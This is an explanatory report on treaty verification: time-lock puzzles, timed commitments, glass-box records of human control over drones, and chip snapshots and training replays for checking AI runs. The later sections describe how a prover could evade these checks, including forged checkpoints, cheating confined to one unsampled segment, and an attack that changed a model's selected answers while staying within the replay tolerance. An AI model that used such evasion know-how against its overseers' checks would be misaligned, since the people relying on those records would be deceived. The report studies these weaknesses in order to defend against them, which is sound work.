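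With small numbers, both routes are easy to follow. Let $p = 7$ and $q = 11$, so $n = 77$, and let $a = 2$ and $t = 7$. Seven squarings give

$$2 \to 4 \to 16 \to 25 \to 9 \to 4 \to 16 \to 25$$

The shortcut uses $\varphi(77) = 6 \times 10 = 60$. Dividing $2^7 = 128$ by 60 leaves 8, and dividing $2^8 = 256$ by 77 leaves 25, the same answer. To seal a key of 40, the maker publishes $40 + 25 = 65$, and a solver who has reached 25 subtracts it from 65 to get the key.

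The shortcut saves almost no work in this small example, but with it the maker of a puzzle of 80 trillion squarings needs only a few thousand multiplications. The example's sequence also repeats every four steps, so a solver could skip ahead. A real puzzle uses large random primes, which almost certainly make the sequence far too long for anyone to reach the point where it repeats.

The puzzle's maker sets the number of squarings by multiplying the delay it wants by the number of squarings per second it expects from the solver. Between rival states, that speed is a guess about the other side's best hardware. If a state seals a record for 365 days and its rival's hardware is four times faster than expected, the seal lasts about 91 days. The state could make the puzzle four times longer to be safe, but a rival whose hardware is only as fast as first expected would then wait four years.

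Rivest and colleagues thought this uncertainty was tolerable in 1996, because consumer computers were nearly as fast as those of large intelligence organisations. They also acknowledged that someone must run a computer continuously to open a puzzle. A solver who starts five years late finishes about five years late. They suggested that the method might be best for delays of less than a month. A verifier that received a new record every day, each with a year's delay, would need 365 machines running at all times.

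### The 35-year puzzle

In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle, LCS35, to mark the 35th anniversary of a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He intended it to take about 35 years to solve. In *Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule*, Rivest (1999) assumed that a solver could do 3,000 squarings a second in the first year, and that this speed would grow by about 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that. At those speeds, a solver would complete 79,685,186,856,218 squarings in 35 years, about 842 times the first year's total.

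Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019 using an ordinary desktop processor. It took him three years and three months according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. A team led by Simon Peffers finished on 10 May after two months, using an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task.

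The speeds in the table follow from the program's assumptions and from the two solvers' times, taking the shorter figure for Fabrot.

| Hardware | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Computer of 1999 | 3,000 | 842 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2019 | 75,000 | 34 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2033 | 207,000 | 12 years |
| Fabrot's desktop computer | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
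| Peffers's FPGA | 15 million | 2 months |

In a talk that year, published as *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest said that his estimate had been within a factor of two, since the answer came after 20 years rather than 35. But Fabrot did not start until about the beginning of 2016. His desktop computer was about ten times faster than the forecast for 2019 and nearly four times faster than the one for 2033, while the FPGA was about 200 times faster than the forecast for 2019. Both solvers still had to do the squarings, but each squaring took much less time than Rivest had predicted.

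For a treaty, the difference between the two solvers is more worrying than the error in the forecast. In the same spring, the FPGA was about 20 times faster than Fabrot's computer, so a puzzle set to take that computer a year would have taken the FPGA about 19 days. Peffers's team was a small collaboration of companies, a foundation and a university. A government that paid for chips designed only for squaring could presumably go faster still, and its rival would not know.

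Rivest then issued a replacement with $2^{56}$ squarings and a 3,072-bit $n$, as ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected time of at least 15 years. The puzzle would take about 150 years at the FPGA's speed, so the estimate again depends on a forecast, here that hardware will on average be about ten times faster. Solving the puzzle is supposed to trigger the opening of a time capsule. If nobody has solved it by September 2033, the laboratory's director will open the capsule anyway, so even this puzzle has a human key holder as a backup.

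### Commitments that the other side can force open

A verifier cannot tell whether an ordinary time-lock puzzle contains a real record until they solve it. A state could seal random digits and leave the agreement long before the verifier finds out. Key holders have the same problem, because nobody can check in advance that their shares will unlock a real record.

*Timed Commitments* (Boneh and Naor, 2000) addresses part of this problem by adding forced opening to an ordinary commitment. If the owner refuses to open the commitment, the other side can open it by performing $2^k$ consecutive squarings. When the owner commits, it also proves that forced opening will succeed and reveal the committed record. Whoever forces the commitment open can then prove the result to others, so they do not have to repeat the work.

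The difficulty is to prove where a trillion squarings will lead without asking the verifier to do them. The owner starts from a number $g$ and sends a short list of its powers,

$$g^{2},\; g^{4},\; g^{16},\; g^{256},\; \ldots,\; g^{2^{2^k}} \pmod N$$

where $N$ is again a product of two secret primes. Each exponent is the square of the one before. The owner proves this in zero knowledge for each neighbouring pair. With $k = 3$ the last exponent is $256 = 2^8$, so three proofs cover eight squarings. With $k = 40$, forty proofs cover about 1.1 trillion. A cheat could pass one run of the whole protocol with a probability of at most 1 in 128, and ten runs reduce this to about 1 in $10^{21}$. The record itself is hidden under a string of bits that a solver obtains near the end of the squarings.

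The proof guarantees that the other side can recover a definite string in the stated number of steps, but not that the string is a list of chips or that the list is true. A state could still commit to nonsense unless it also proved something about the content, for example that the string is the record behind a hash it handed over earlier.

A simpler design links a puzzle to an ordinary commitment, but it reveals cheating only once the puzzle is solved. *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (Mohammed, Abadi and Mahdi, 2026) uses this design to let a customer prove to the public that a quantum computing company did its work correctly. The company could forge a proof if it had the customer's secret checking key, so the customer must not release the key too soon. The customer seals the key and a nonce in a puzzle and publishes a commitment to the key made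 with that nonce. Whoever solves the puzzle can then confirm that the key is the original one. Publishing the key later would be simpler, but the customer would have to remain available or have a trusted party hold the key. A verifier faces the same problem when the prover may leave the agreement before opening its commitment.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, combine a puzzle with key holders. They wanted to let a government read a few suspects' messages without enabling it to read everyone's. Each citizen's key goes into a "time capsule" that takes a set amount of computing to open, and several trustees each receive a piece of it. On receipt, the trustees can check that the capsule contains the right key and that the delay is as claimed. Too few pieces reveal nothing about the capsule, so the government cannot start computing until enough trustees have released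 theirs.

In a treaty, this would let the delay start with an event, such as a state's withdrawal, instead of the day of signing. The state would have some warning before its records became readable, and perhaps time to return to the talks. The limit on mass opening would be less useful. Opening millions of capsules is expensive even for a government, but a state with 150 secret sites has only 150 capsules. A rival with 150 machines could open them all in the time it takes to open one.

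Forced opening seems most useful for short delays, where being off by a factor of 20 does little harm. It could stop a state from backing out of a joint random draw after seeing the other side's number. Boneh and Naor list joint coin-flipping among the uses of their scheme. With $k = 36$ and 2019 hardware, the FPGA would need about 75 minutes to force a commitment open, which is long enough for both sides to exchange commitments. If one side then refused to open its commitment, the other could force it open on an ordinary desktop computer in about a day, so neither state would gain anything by refusing.

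### Quantum computers

Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could factor $n$ and then use the maker's shortcut to open a puzzle at once, however many squarings it was supposed to take. Boneh and Naor's timed commitments would fail for the same reason. The drand beacon relies on different mathematics, but Gailly and colleagues say a quantum computer would break that too and expose all the data sealed with the beacon.

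drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* (2023) considered it unlikely that anyone would build a quantum computer capable of breaking the scheme within five to ten years, and concluded that users could expect at least five years of security. Timed release is less exposed to this threat than most encryption, because the record has to stay secret only until its opening date. A quantum computer that appears in 2035 does no damage to a record that was due to open in 2028. A record sealed for twenty years is at greater risk, since a rival can store the encrypted copy and open it once such a machine exists. Even then, the hashes would still bind the prover to its record, because factoring does not help anyone find a second record with the same hash.

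Researchers have also built puzzles that don't rely on factoring. Mohammed and colleagues cite recent ones based on learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is also hard for quantum computers. These puzzles would remove the shortcut, but a state would still have to guess how fast its rival can carry out the steps.

### Delayed disclosure in proposals for AI

No published proposal for an AI treaty appears to rely on a time-lock puzzle. Some ideas for checking AI companies do include delayed disclosure. The main difficulty in checking companies is that outsiders cannot tell whether the model a company tested is the one it sells.

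In one such scheme, a company would publish a hash of each released version of a model as part of the model's name. It would run its safety tests inside trusted hardware, a device that others rely on to run only the agreed program and to report accurately what it ran, and the device would record complete transcripts. The company would also put an exact copy of the model in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance. After the release, anyone could check the copy against the published hash, rerun the tests and compare the answers with the transcripts. A company that had tested one model and sold another, or had edited the transcripts, could expect to be caught. For the comparison to work, the company would have to run the model in a way that gives repeatable outputs.

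Release can depend on an event instead of a date. The copy could be published once publicly available models have overtaken it on every risk that evaluators track, since publishing it should then add little danger. Key holders can tie release to such an event, which is not possible with a puzzle. In one version of Gailly and colleagues' scheme, the network signs a statement of conditions once they are met, and the signature opens every record sealed under that statement. Their example uses conditions that a computer can check, such as the round number and the amount of money in a pool. But someone would have to judge whether a model had become harmless, and rival states could easily disagree.

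A fixed date would avoid the argument, but nobody could then postpone the release if the model still looked dangerous. Rivals could reduce that risk by restricting who can read the record. Gailly and colleagues point out that an owner can encrypt a message for a chosen recipient, then encrypt the result again so that it opens on the set date. On that date the public would get only another encrypted file, and a joint inspection body with the key to it could run the tests without publishing the weights.

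A state would take a much greater risk with its weights than with its test transcripts, because a seal that failed early would give the rival the model itself rather than just a record of how it performed. The state could put the transcripts under timed release, hand over only a hash of the weights, and keep the model at home for inspectors to test there. It could then still withhold the model by leaving the agreement.

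## Hashed records of human control over weapons

A drone that fires only on a person's command can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, because the difference may be a single software setting. This makes it harder to check than a missile silo, which a state can open to let satellites see that it is empty. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way around this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Each state would seal a record of every attack as it happened, and open it later if anyone questioned whether a human had made the decision.

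### Checking the decision instead of the software

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, gun mounts and missing crew compartments. But according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. The proposal therefore allows weapons that people operate remotely and prohibits those that select and attack targets on their own.

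Inspecting software is a poor way to enforce that rule because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and could install a different program as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even well-documented code is hard to read and that a state could deliberately obscure it. He and Altmann would instead require an accountable person to decide on each use of force. A state can offer evidence that a particular officer ordered a particular strike, even if it can hardly prove that its drone has no autonomous mode.

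The treaty would have to define what counts as a decision. A 2012 US directive treated a weapon as semi-autonomous if a human operator selected the targets. Gubrud and Altmann object that the directive did not explain what selecting involves. They ask whether it is enough for the operator to say "go" when the screen shows only one group of targets. They suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select a target wherever there is any ambiguity, and another to fire. The commander would also need enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful without relying on the machine's assessment.

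They would make exceptions for systems that intercept shells and missiles arriving too fast for people to react. Such systems would have to protect people, operate under human supervision and never attack human targets on their own.

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, doubts that anyone can draw such lines. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, Kendall (2026) points out that an autonomous air defence system can also attack a civilian airliner, and he sees no way to make a ban effective now that lethal autonomy is essentially here. Requiring a human decision for each attack avoids much of the need to sort weapons into types, but the exceptions still require some sorting. The record of an automatic interception would contain no command to fire, so inspectors would have to judge whether there had been time for a human to give one.

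### One attack, from command to inquiry

Every control station and every remotely operated weapon would carry a "glass box", a tamper-resistant recorder whose design is public. The state operating the weapon is the prover, and a treaty organisation is the verifier. An attack might go as follows (the times are invented).

1. At 14:02:10 an operator selects a vehicle on the screen. The control station is recording the images and data the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The record also includes codes for the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored on physical keys that the two must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work.
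2. At 14:02:25 the operator gives the command to fire. The station's glass box hashes the record of the selection and the command, and stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier".
3. At 14:02:27 the drone launches a missile. The drone's glass box detects the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. The station immediately sends its identifier to the drone, whose glass box stores a copy.
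5. A few weeks later, inspectors from the treaty organisation check that both boxes work and download the hashes and times. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. Eight months later, the organisation receives evidence that the drone reacted too quickly for a human to have been in control. It asks for the records, and the state hands them over.

The organisation hashes the records and compares the results with the hashes it holds. It then checks that the command came before the launch. This check works here only if the two clocks agree to within two seconds. The copy of the identifier on the drone shows that the drone and the station were in contact. Investigators then examine the video to see whether a person chose the target and ordered the attack.

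In the 2013 version, the organisation may request a record only when it has enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Gubrud later suggested possibly adding a quota of random checks. Altmann allows both kinds of check, after a delay of months but probably not much more than a year. He says one sign of a violation would be a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

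### What the sealed record proves

If the hashes match, the state has not altered the record since the glass box hashed it. A state accused of an unlawful attack has a strong motive to edit the video. With the glass box in place, it would have to produce a false version within seconds of the attack, before it knew whether anyone would complain.

But a state could feed the recorder fake images of an operator while software gave the command, and the hashes and times would still be consistent. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and claim only that a state can generate evidence of the command that is hard to forge.

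A genuine video also shows little about how freely the operator judged, because someone who approves every target the software suggests may look much like someone who considers each one. The 15 seconds between selection and command in the example are weak evidence of thought, while 200 approvals in a row at two-second intervals would be fairly strong evidence against it. Random checks do not solve this problem. Investigators could watch all 3,200 two-minute records in about 107 hours, but they might not recognise a violation when they saw one.

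The hashes also cannot show that the state logged every attack. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register all remotely operated weapons, but a state could keep some drones off the register, just as it could leave a site out of a declaration. But an attack is harder to hide than a site because it often leaves witnesses and wreckage. Investigators can start from a known strike and look for an identifier whose time matches. If there is none, they have reason to suspect an unregistered weapon, although they still have to find out whose it was.

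*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) describes evidence that investigators could collect without the attacker's help. A recovered drone that has no means of receiving commands probably acted autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Hundreds of drones attacking together are unlikely to have an operator each, though they may be following routes programmed in advance. Military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data to prevent this analysis. Such evidence seems most useful as grounds for demanding a sealed record, which could then support or contradict it.

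### Secrecy, lost weapons and new software

Altmann agrees that monitoring attacks as they happen would reveal too much to an enemy. He argues that hashed records avoid this problem because the hashes cannot be turned back into video and the state opens a record only when it no longer affects the fighting. He also expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

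This answer is more convincing for the hashes than for the opened records. A war can last longer than a year, and old video may still show how well a drone's sensors work. Harack and colleagues warn that human investigators would inevitably learn more than they needed to about a state's operations, personnel and equipment. Software could examine the records instead, but turning the laws of war into rules that a program can check would be extremely difficult.

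Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a state could reveal only selected details of an attack. To do this, the state would have to commit to each part of a record separately, for example in a Merkle tree, instead of hashing the whole record at once. Gubrud and Altmann also say that leaked identifiers would expose only gibberish, but the time stamps would show when and how often the state attacked. Harack and colleagues suggest sending commitments in daily or weekly bundles, or under one Merkle tree, to hide how many devices a state is using.

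If an enemy shoots down a drone before the state and the inspectors have downloaded its data, the drone's half of the evidence may be lost. For weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data just beforehand to the control station, which would then compute both hashes. But the weapon would then no longer provide an independent check on the station. This could affect a large share of attacks, since Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, and drones are often cheap enough to be expendable.

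Jamming could also make an honest state look guilty. If an enemy cuts the radio link just after the command, the drone never receives the identifier, and investigators would find the same gap in the records that an autonomous attack would leave. Armed forces find autonomy most attractive when their radio links are being jammed.

The scheme does not depend on inspecting the weapon's software, so it avoids the problem of software that changes after an inspection. To make such inspections more acceptable, Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes that inspectors examine only the subsystems that control critical functions, such as releasing a weapon, and trace where their instructions come from. The rest of the drone could remain secret, and inspectors would assume that it contained AI. They would also hash the approved code to detect changes at the next visit. However, a state could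 install different code after one visit and restore the approved version before the next.

The instructions could also come from outside the drone. Harack and colleagues note that an automated system at a remote station could send the command to fire, although the drone would have to stay in contact with that station. They also consider proving that a drone has too little computing power for full autonomy, which could reveal design details that help an enemy, and locking an approved AI model to the drone's hardware, which would prevent software updates and needs hardware that does not yet exist. Chips inside a drone could also check rules, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cautions that if they only verify conduct and do not enforce the rules, a state could stop the verification and break its commitments at any time.

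Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They conclude that detailed regulation of AI in mobile weapons faces severe political challenges, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary counter it. Hashed logs need no speculative technology, but drones that operate for months may not have room to store all their data. Storing the data at a military facility instead makes it harder to know whether they match what the drone did. Checks made years later might still deter some abuses, though other states may not trust a system that lets the prover delay them for so long.

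In 2014 Gubrud wrote that the scheme could support rigorous verification and should be enough to deter states from using fully autonomous weapons. Altmann was more cautious in 2024. He still considered after-the-fact checks adequate, but said that researchers needed to systematically study possible ways to cheat and that the glass boxes needed development and testing.

### The Trump-Xi understanding

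Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

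Neither government has described any monitoring, and it is not clear what anyone would monitor. Centrum.cz asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval covers an operation, software could choose a thousand targets without breaking the rule, and a record of each strike would be largely irrelevant. Gubrud and Altmann's records would be much more useful if each strike needed a human decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Even complete and genuine records might not reveal this reliance.

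A treaty requiring such records is not close. On 21 November 2026, the states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules and that any member can block a decision.

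Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. A state would probably open the records that helped its case and keep the others sealed. But if the state deposited a hash for every attack from now on, a future treaty could require it to open the sealed records too.

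## Hashed snapshots of a model in training

Chips look the same after a training run as before it, so investigators can't tell by looking at them what they were used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a 2022 language model), Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips themselves should record evidence of what they were training, so that governments could check rules on large training runs, such as a cap on total computation or a ban on certain training data. Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

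### From a chip's memory to a declared run

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, interrupts training at random moments to copy the shard to the owner's storage and hash it. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that only it can change. The moments are random because an owner who knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

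For every training run, the prover keeps a transcript containing the training data in the order of use, the settings and random seeds, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The prover gives the verifier only hashes of this material. When an inspector finds a snapshot hash on a chip, the prover has to say which declared run it came from and show that this run would have produced it. If no declared run fits, the verifier has evidence of a hidden one. The prover must keep transcripts of small runs too, because an inspector cannot tell from a single shard how large its run was.

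Inspectors can visit the chip, or the prover can send it to a neutral site, since servers are easy to remove. They check the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit considers this inspection necessary because a state with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their security features, though usually only by damaging them in ways that would be hard to hide.

### How many chips to inspect

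Suppose two states ban training runs of more than $H = 9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and one of them owns $C = 100{,}000$ Nvidia H100 chips. Shavit puts each chip's speed at $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $a = 8.64 \times 10^{19}$ a day.

Snapshots from the first $H$ operations don't prove a violation, because the state could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. The calculation therefore covers a run of at least $2H$ operations and counts only snapshots from its second half. That half would take a single chip about 115,000 days. If the state spreads it over $T = 365$ days, it needs at least 314 chips, or 0.314% of its stock.

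Each chip logs $f = 0.1$ snapshots a day on average, and the verifier inspects a new sample every $T_m = 30$ days. A chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of logging at least one snapshot. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence is therefore

$$q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right) = 0.00314 \times 0.950 \approx 0.00298$$

Under the same sampling formula as for committed records, a 90% chance of catching the run requires

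$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.9)}{\ln(1-q)} \approx 771$$

inspections a year, or about 63 in each 30-day round.

The state gains little by changing its pace. If it used all 100,000 chips, it would finish the second half in just over a day, and only about 11% of the chips would log a snapshot. But the next 63 inspections would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of those chips. If it used fewer chips for longer, the verifier would have more rounds to find them. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times longer would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%.

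The number of inspections depends strongly on the size of the run. Shavit gives these yearly totals for the same 90% chance:

| Limit on a run (operations) | Stock of 100,000 chips | Stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ (GPT-3, a model from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 771 | 77,200 |
| $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 | 6,020 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ | too few chips to train it in a year | 58 |

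Faster chips make the task harder, because fewer of them can complete the same run. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that the $10^{25}$ limit would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The 90% figure includes cases where the verifier finds the evidence up to a month after the run ends, when the state may already have copied the finished model. To catch a run earlier, the verifier can plan its inspections around a fraction of the limit. Using a tenth of the limit would require about ten times as many inspections. The calculation also assumes that the verifier has a complete list of the state's chips, which would require governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

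### Replaying part of a transcript

Inspections show that a run took place, but the prover could still lie about what the run involved. Repeating the whole run would cost as much computing as the original. Shavit therefore adapts proof-of-learning, an earlier method for showing who trained a model, which replays only selected segments:

1. The prover commits to its data, settings and checkpoints.
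2. The verifier draws a segment at random, for example the one between checkpoints 217 and 218.
3. The prover loads the two checkpoints and the data between them into a "trusted cluster". This is a group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage.
4. The cluster confirms that the files match the committed hashes.
5. It starts from checkpoint 217, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the committed checkpoint 218.
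6. It reports only whether the prover passed.

To check a chip's snapshot, the cluster repeats the training up to the step at which the chip took it and compares the resulting shard of the weights with the saved one. The saved shard has to match its hash exactly, but the replayed shard only has to be close to the saved one.

The verifier must draw the segment after the prover has committed. Suppose the prover trained on forbidden data and declares a harmless dataset instead. If it knew that the verifier would ask for segment 217, it could take any set of weights as checkpoint 217, train on the harmless data for one segment and submit the result as checkpoint 218. The replay would match, even though neither checkpoint came from the declared run.

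Once the state has committed to every checkpoint, each segment must start where the previous one ended, and the chain must lead from the initial weights to the real final model. If the harmless data would not produce that model, at least one segment must be false, and the state cannot know whether the verifier will choose it.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, uses the prover's commitments and a public random number released afterwards to choose which segments of the training transcript to check. If the choice depended only on the commitments, a prover could prepare many slightly different transcripts and submit one whose false segments would not be checked.

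As with other random samples, a state can evade detection by concentrating its cheating in one place. It could carry out a second, harmless run and then jump to the forbidden model in a single segment. A verifier that replayed 60 of 500 segments would find that jump only 12% of the time. Measuring how far the weights move between checkpoints takes less compute, and a jump to a different model should stand out. Shavit allows for a prover willing to carry out such a second run, a case that proof-of-learning did not have to cover.

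The prover could also claim that its "random" starting weights happened to be close to the finished model. Shavit would prevent this by requiring the prover to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known formula. A more sophisticated prover could invent training examples that push the weights in the direction it wants. If the chip logs a hash of the data and settings before training starts, the prover has to choose them before it knows which weights it will need to explain. Committing to the data in advance is difficult in some forms of reinforcement learning, where the model helps to generate the data during training.

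Shavit did not claim to have a secure method for checking transcripts, and left finding one as an open problem. Until one is found, the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a prover has to commit to a forgery without knowing all the tests it must pass.

### The 2023 tests for training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests cheap enough to run on every segment. They use the fact that a model performs unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define memorisation as

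$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, average memorisation peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the segment containing the examples and then gradually declined. If a prover invents a checkpoint, the expected peak should be missing.

The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover skipped. The verifier measures how much the memorisation of each example rises during a segment, and finds the level that 10% of unseen examples fall below. Skipped examples should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below that level too. If only 3% of all declared examples do, the prover can have skipped at most about 30% of the declared data.

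Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. But the memorisation test detects missing data better than extra data. If a state trained on everything it declared and also mixed in forbidden texts, the declared examples would still show their peaks, and the verifier would have to replay a segment to find the additions. The tests also require the prover to show its data and weights to a verifier it trusts to keep them secret. A rival state would not accept this without something like the trusted cluster.

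Choi and colleagues presented the tests as an initial proposal, without a proof of security. Su and colleagues later tested a version of the memorisation check on its own, against an attacker that adjusted the training to change a model's answers in 100 selected cases. The attacker succeeded in 86% of them without failing the check.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

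AI chips keep more digits, but they add many numbers in parallel. How they group the numbers depends on the chip type, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the chip processes together. On a busy server, the batch size changes with customer demand.

These tiny differences can alter a model's answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one large language model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely next word. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme for proving what a language model computed, 16 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics processor produced the same text as the first run. Training compounds these differences because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so two honest runs gradually diverge.

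A verifier that demands identical weights would therefore accuse honest states, so the usual test measures the distance between the replayed checkpoint and the committed one and accepts a close match. This makes some cheating possible, and Su and colleagues found that the test could be far too permissive. With 2,000 training steps between checkpoints, their attacker could change all the selected answers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, while staying within the allowed distance. In another experiment, a similar attack changed the model's accuracy on ordinary test data by only 0.02 percentage points, so testing the finished model would not have revealed it.

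How much this matters depends on the treaty. A small tolerance should barely weaken a cap on the size of training runs, because the weights of an entirely different model would fall well outside the tolerance. A ban on certain capabilities or hidden behaviour is harder to enforce, because small changes in training may be enough to produce them.

### Exact replay for models in use

A state may claim that a chip was only running a finished model (inference), and the verifier needs a way to check this too. Inference is easier to replay than training because it involves no long chain of weight updates.

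Karvonen and colleagues accept that replays differ, but limit how much a prover can cheat. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the prover and the verifier use the same random seed, more than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, the verifier measures how close it came to choosing the prover's token. Rounding errors mostly change the choice between nearly tied tokens, while a different model produces larger gaps. The method could almost perfectly identify models compressed to 4-bit numbers after checking 300 tokens.

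The test's sensitivity depends on how well the verifier's equipment matches the prover's. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for several types of chip, their standard test could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's choices. It also missed a fault that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. Matching the equipment solved this, and so did giving more weight to rare, large deviations when scoring.

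*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information about the run. In tests on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software and other conditions stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The only truly random results came from programs that let parallel parts of the chip add to a total in whatever order they finished. Cankaya found this in a few programs for compressed models and says it has become rare in modern inference software.

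For an exact replay, the prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Cankaya used such information to build an emulator that runs on ordinary processors. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in one part of Qwen3-4B. With such an emulator, the verifier would not need the prover's chips. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 random requests a day to a large model would take at least 30 server processors.

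Exact replay can also reveal hidden work through rounding errors. If a prover secretly processes extra inputs alongside the declared ones, the larger batch can change the last digits of the declared results. However, batch size often made no difference while the model was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, and it makes none if the prover uses software designed to give the same result at every batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that obtains repeatable results by fixing the chip type, the software and the order of the sums, which makes replay simpler. A treaty might instead require software whose results depend on batch size, so that inspectors can detect hidden work.

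### OVIG and its trust assumptions

Cankaya's experiments did not cover training, which uses additional operations that can add numbers in an unpredictable order. Exact replay of training is possible with suitable software, but Su and colleagues consider it difficult to use across different chips. OVIG therefore relies on a tighter tolerance instead.

In OVIG, a customer publishes the starting model, data and training procedure, and a provider trains the model. The provider saves the training state every $s$ steps and commits to each saved state. A committee then replays randomly chosen intervals. At the end of each interval, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which the next training step would move the weights, for both the replayed weights and the committed ones. It compares the differences between the two gradients, across the whole range of values, with a limit set using honest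 runs on ten types of chip. This comparison is more likely than a single measure of distance to reveal a large change in a few places.

When the committee opened the affected interval, OVIG caught every tested case in which a provider skipped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with less precision or altered the data. An attacker who knew the limit and stayed just inside it changed none of the selected answers. Honest intervals failed at most 1.1% of the time, in a test that applied a limit set on one dataset to another. With checks on 5% of the intervals and $s = 2{,}000$, verification increased computation by 14.3%.

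Su and colleagues state six assumptions, which are easier to satisfy in a commercial contract than between rival states:

- Nobody can change a commitment after the provider has posted it.
- The provider cannot predict which intervals the committee will check.
- Most committee members are honest.
- Whoever sets the limit on gradient differences does so honestly.
- The provider keeps its evidence and opens it when asked.
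- Everyone involved acts to maximise their expected payoff.

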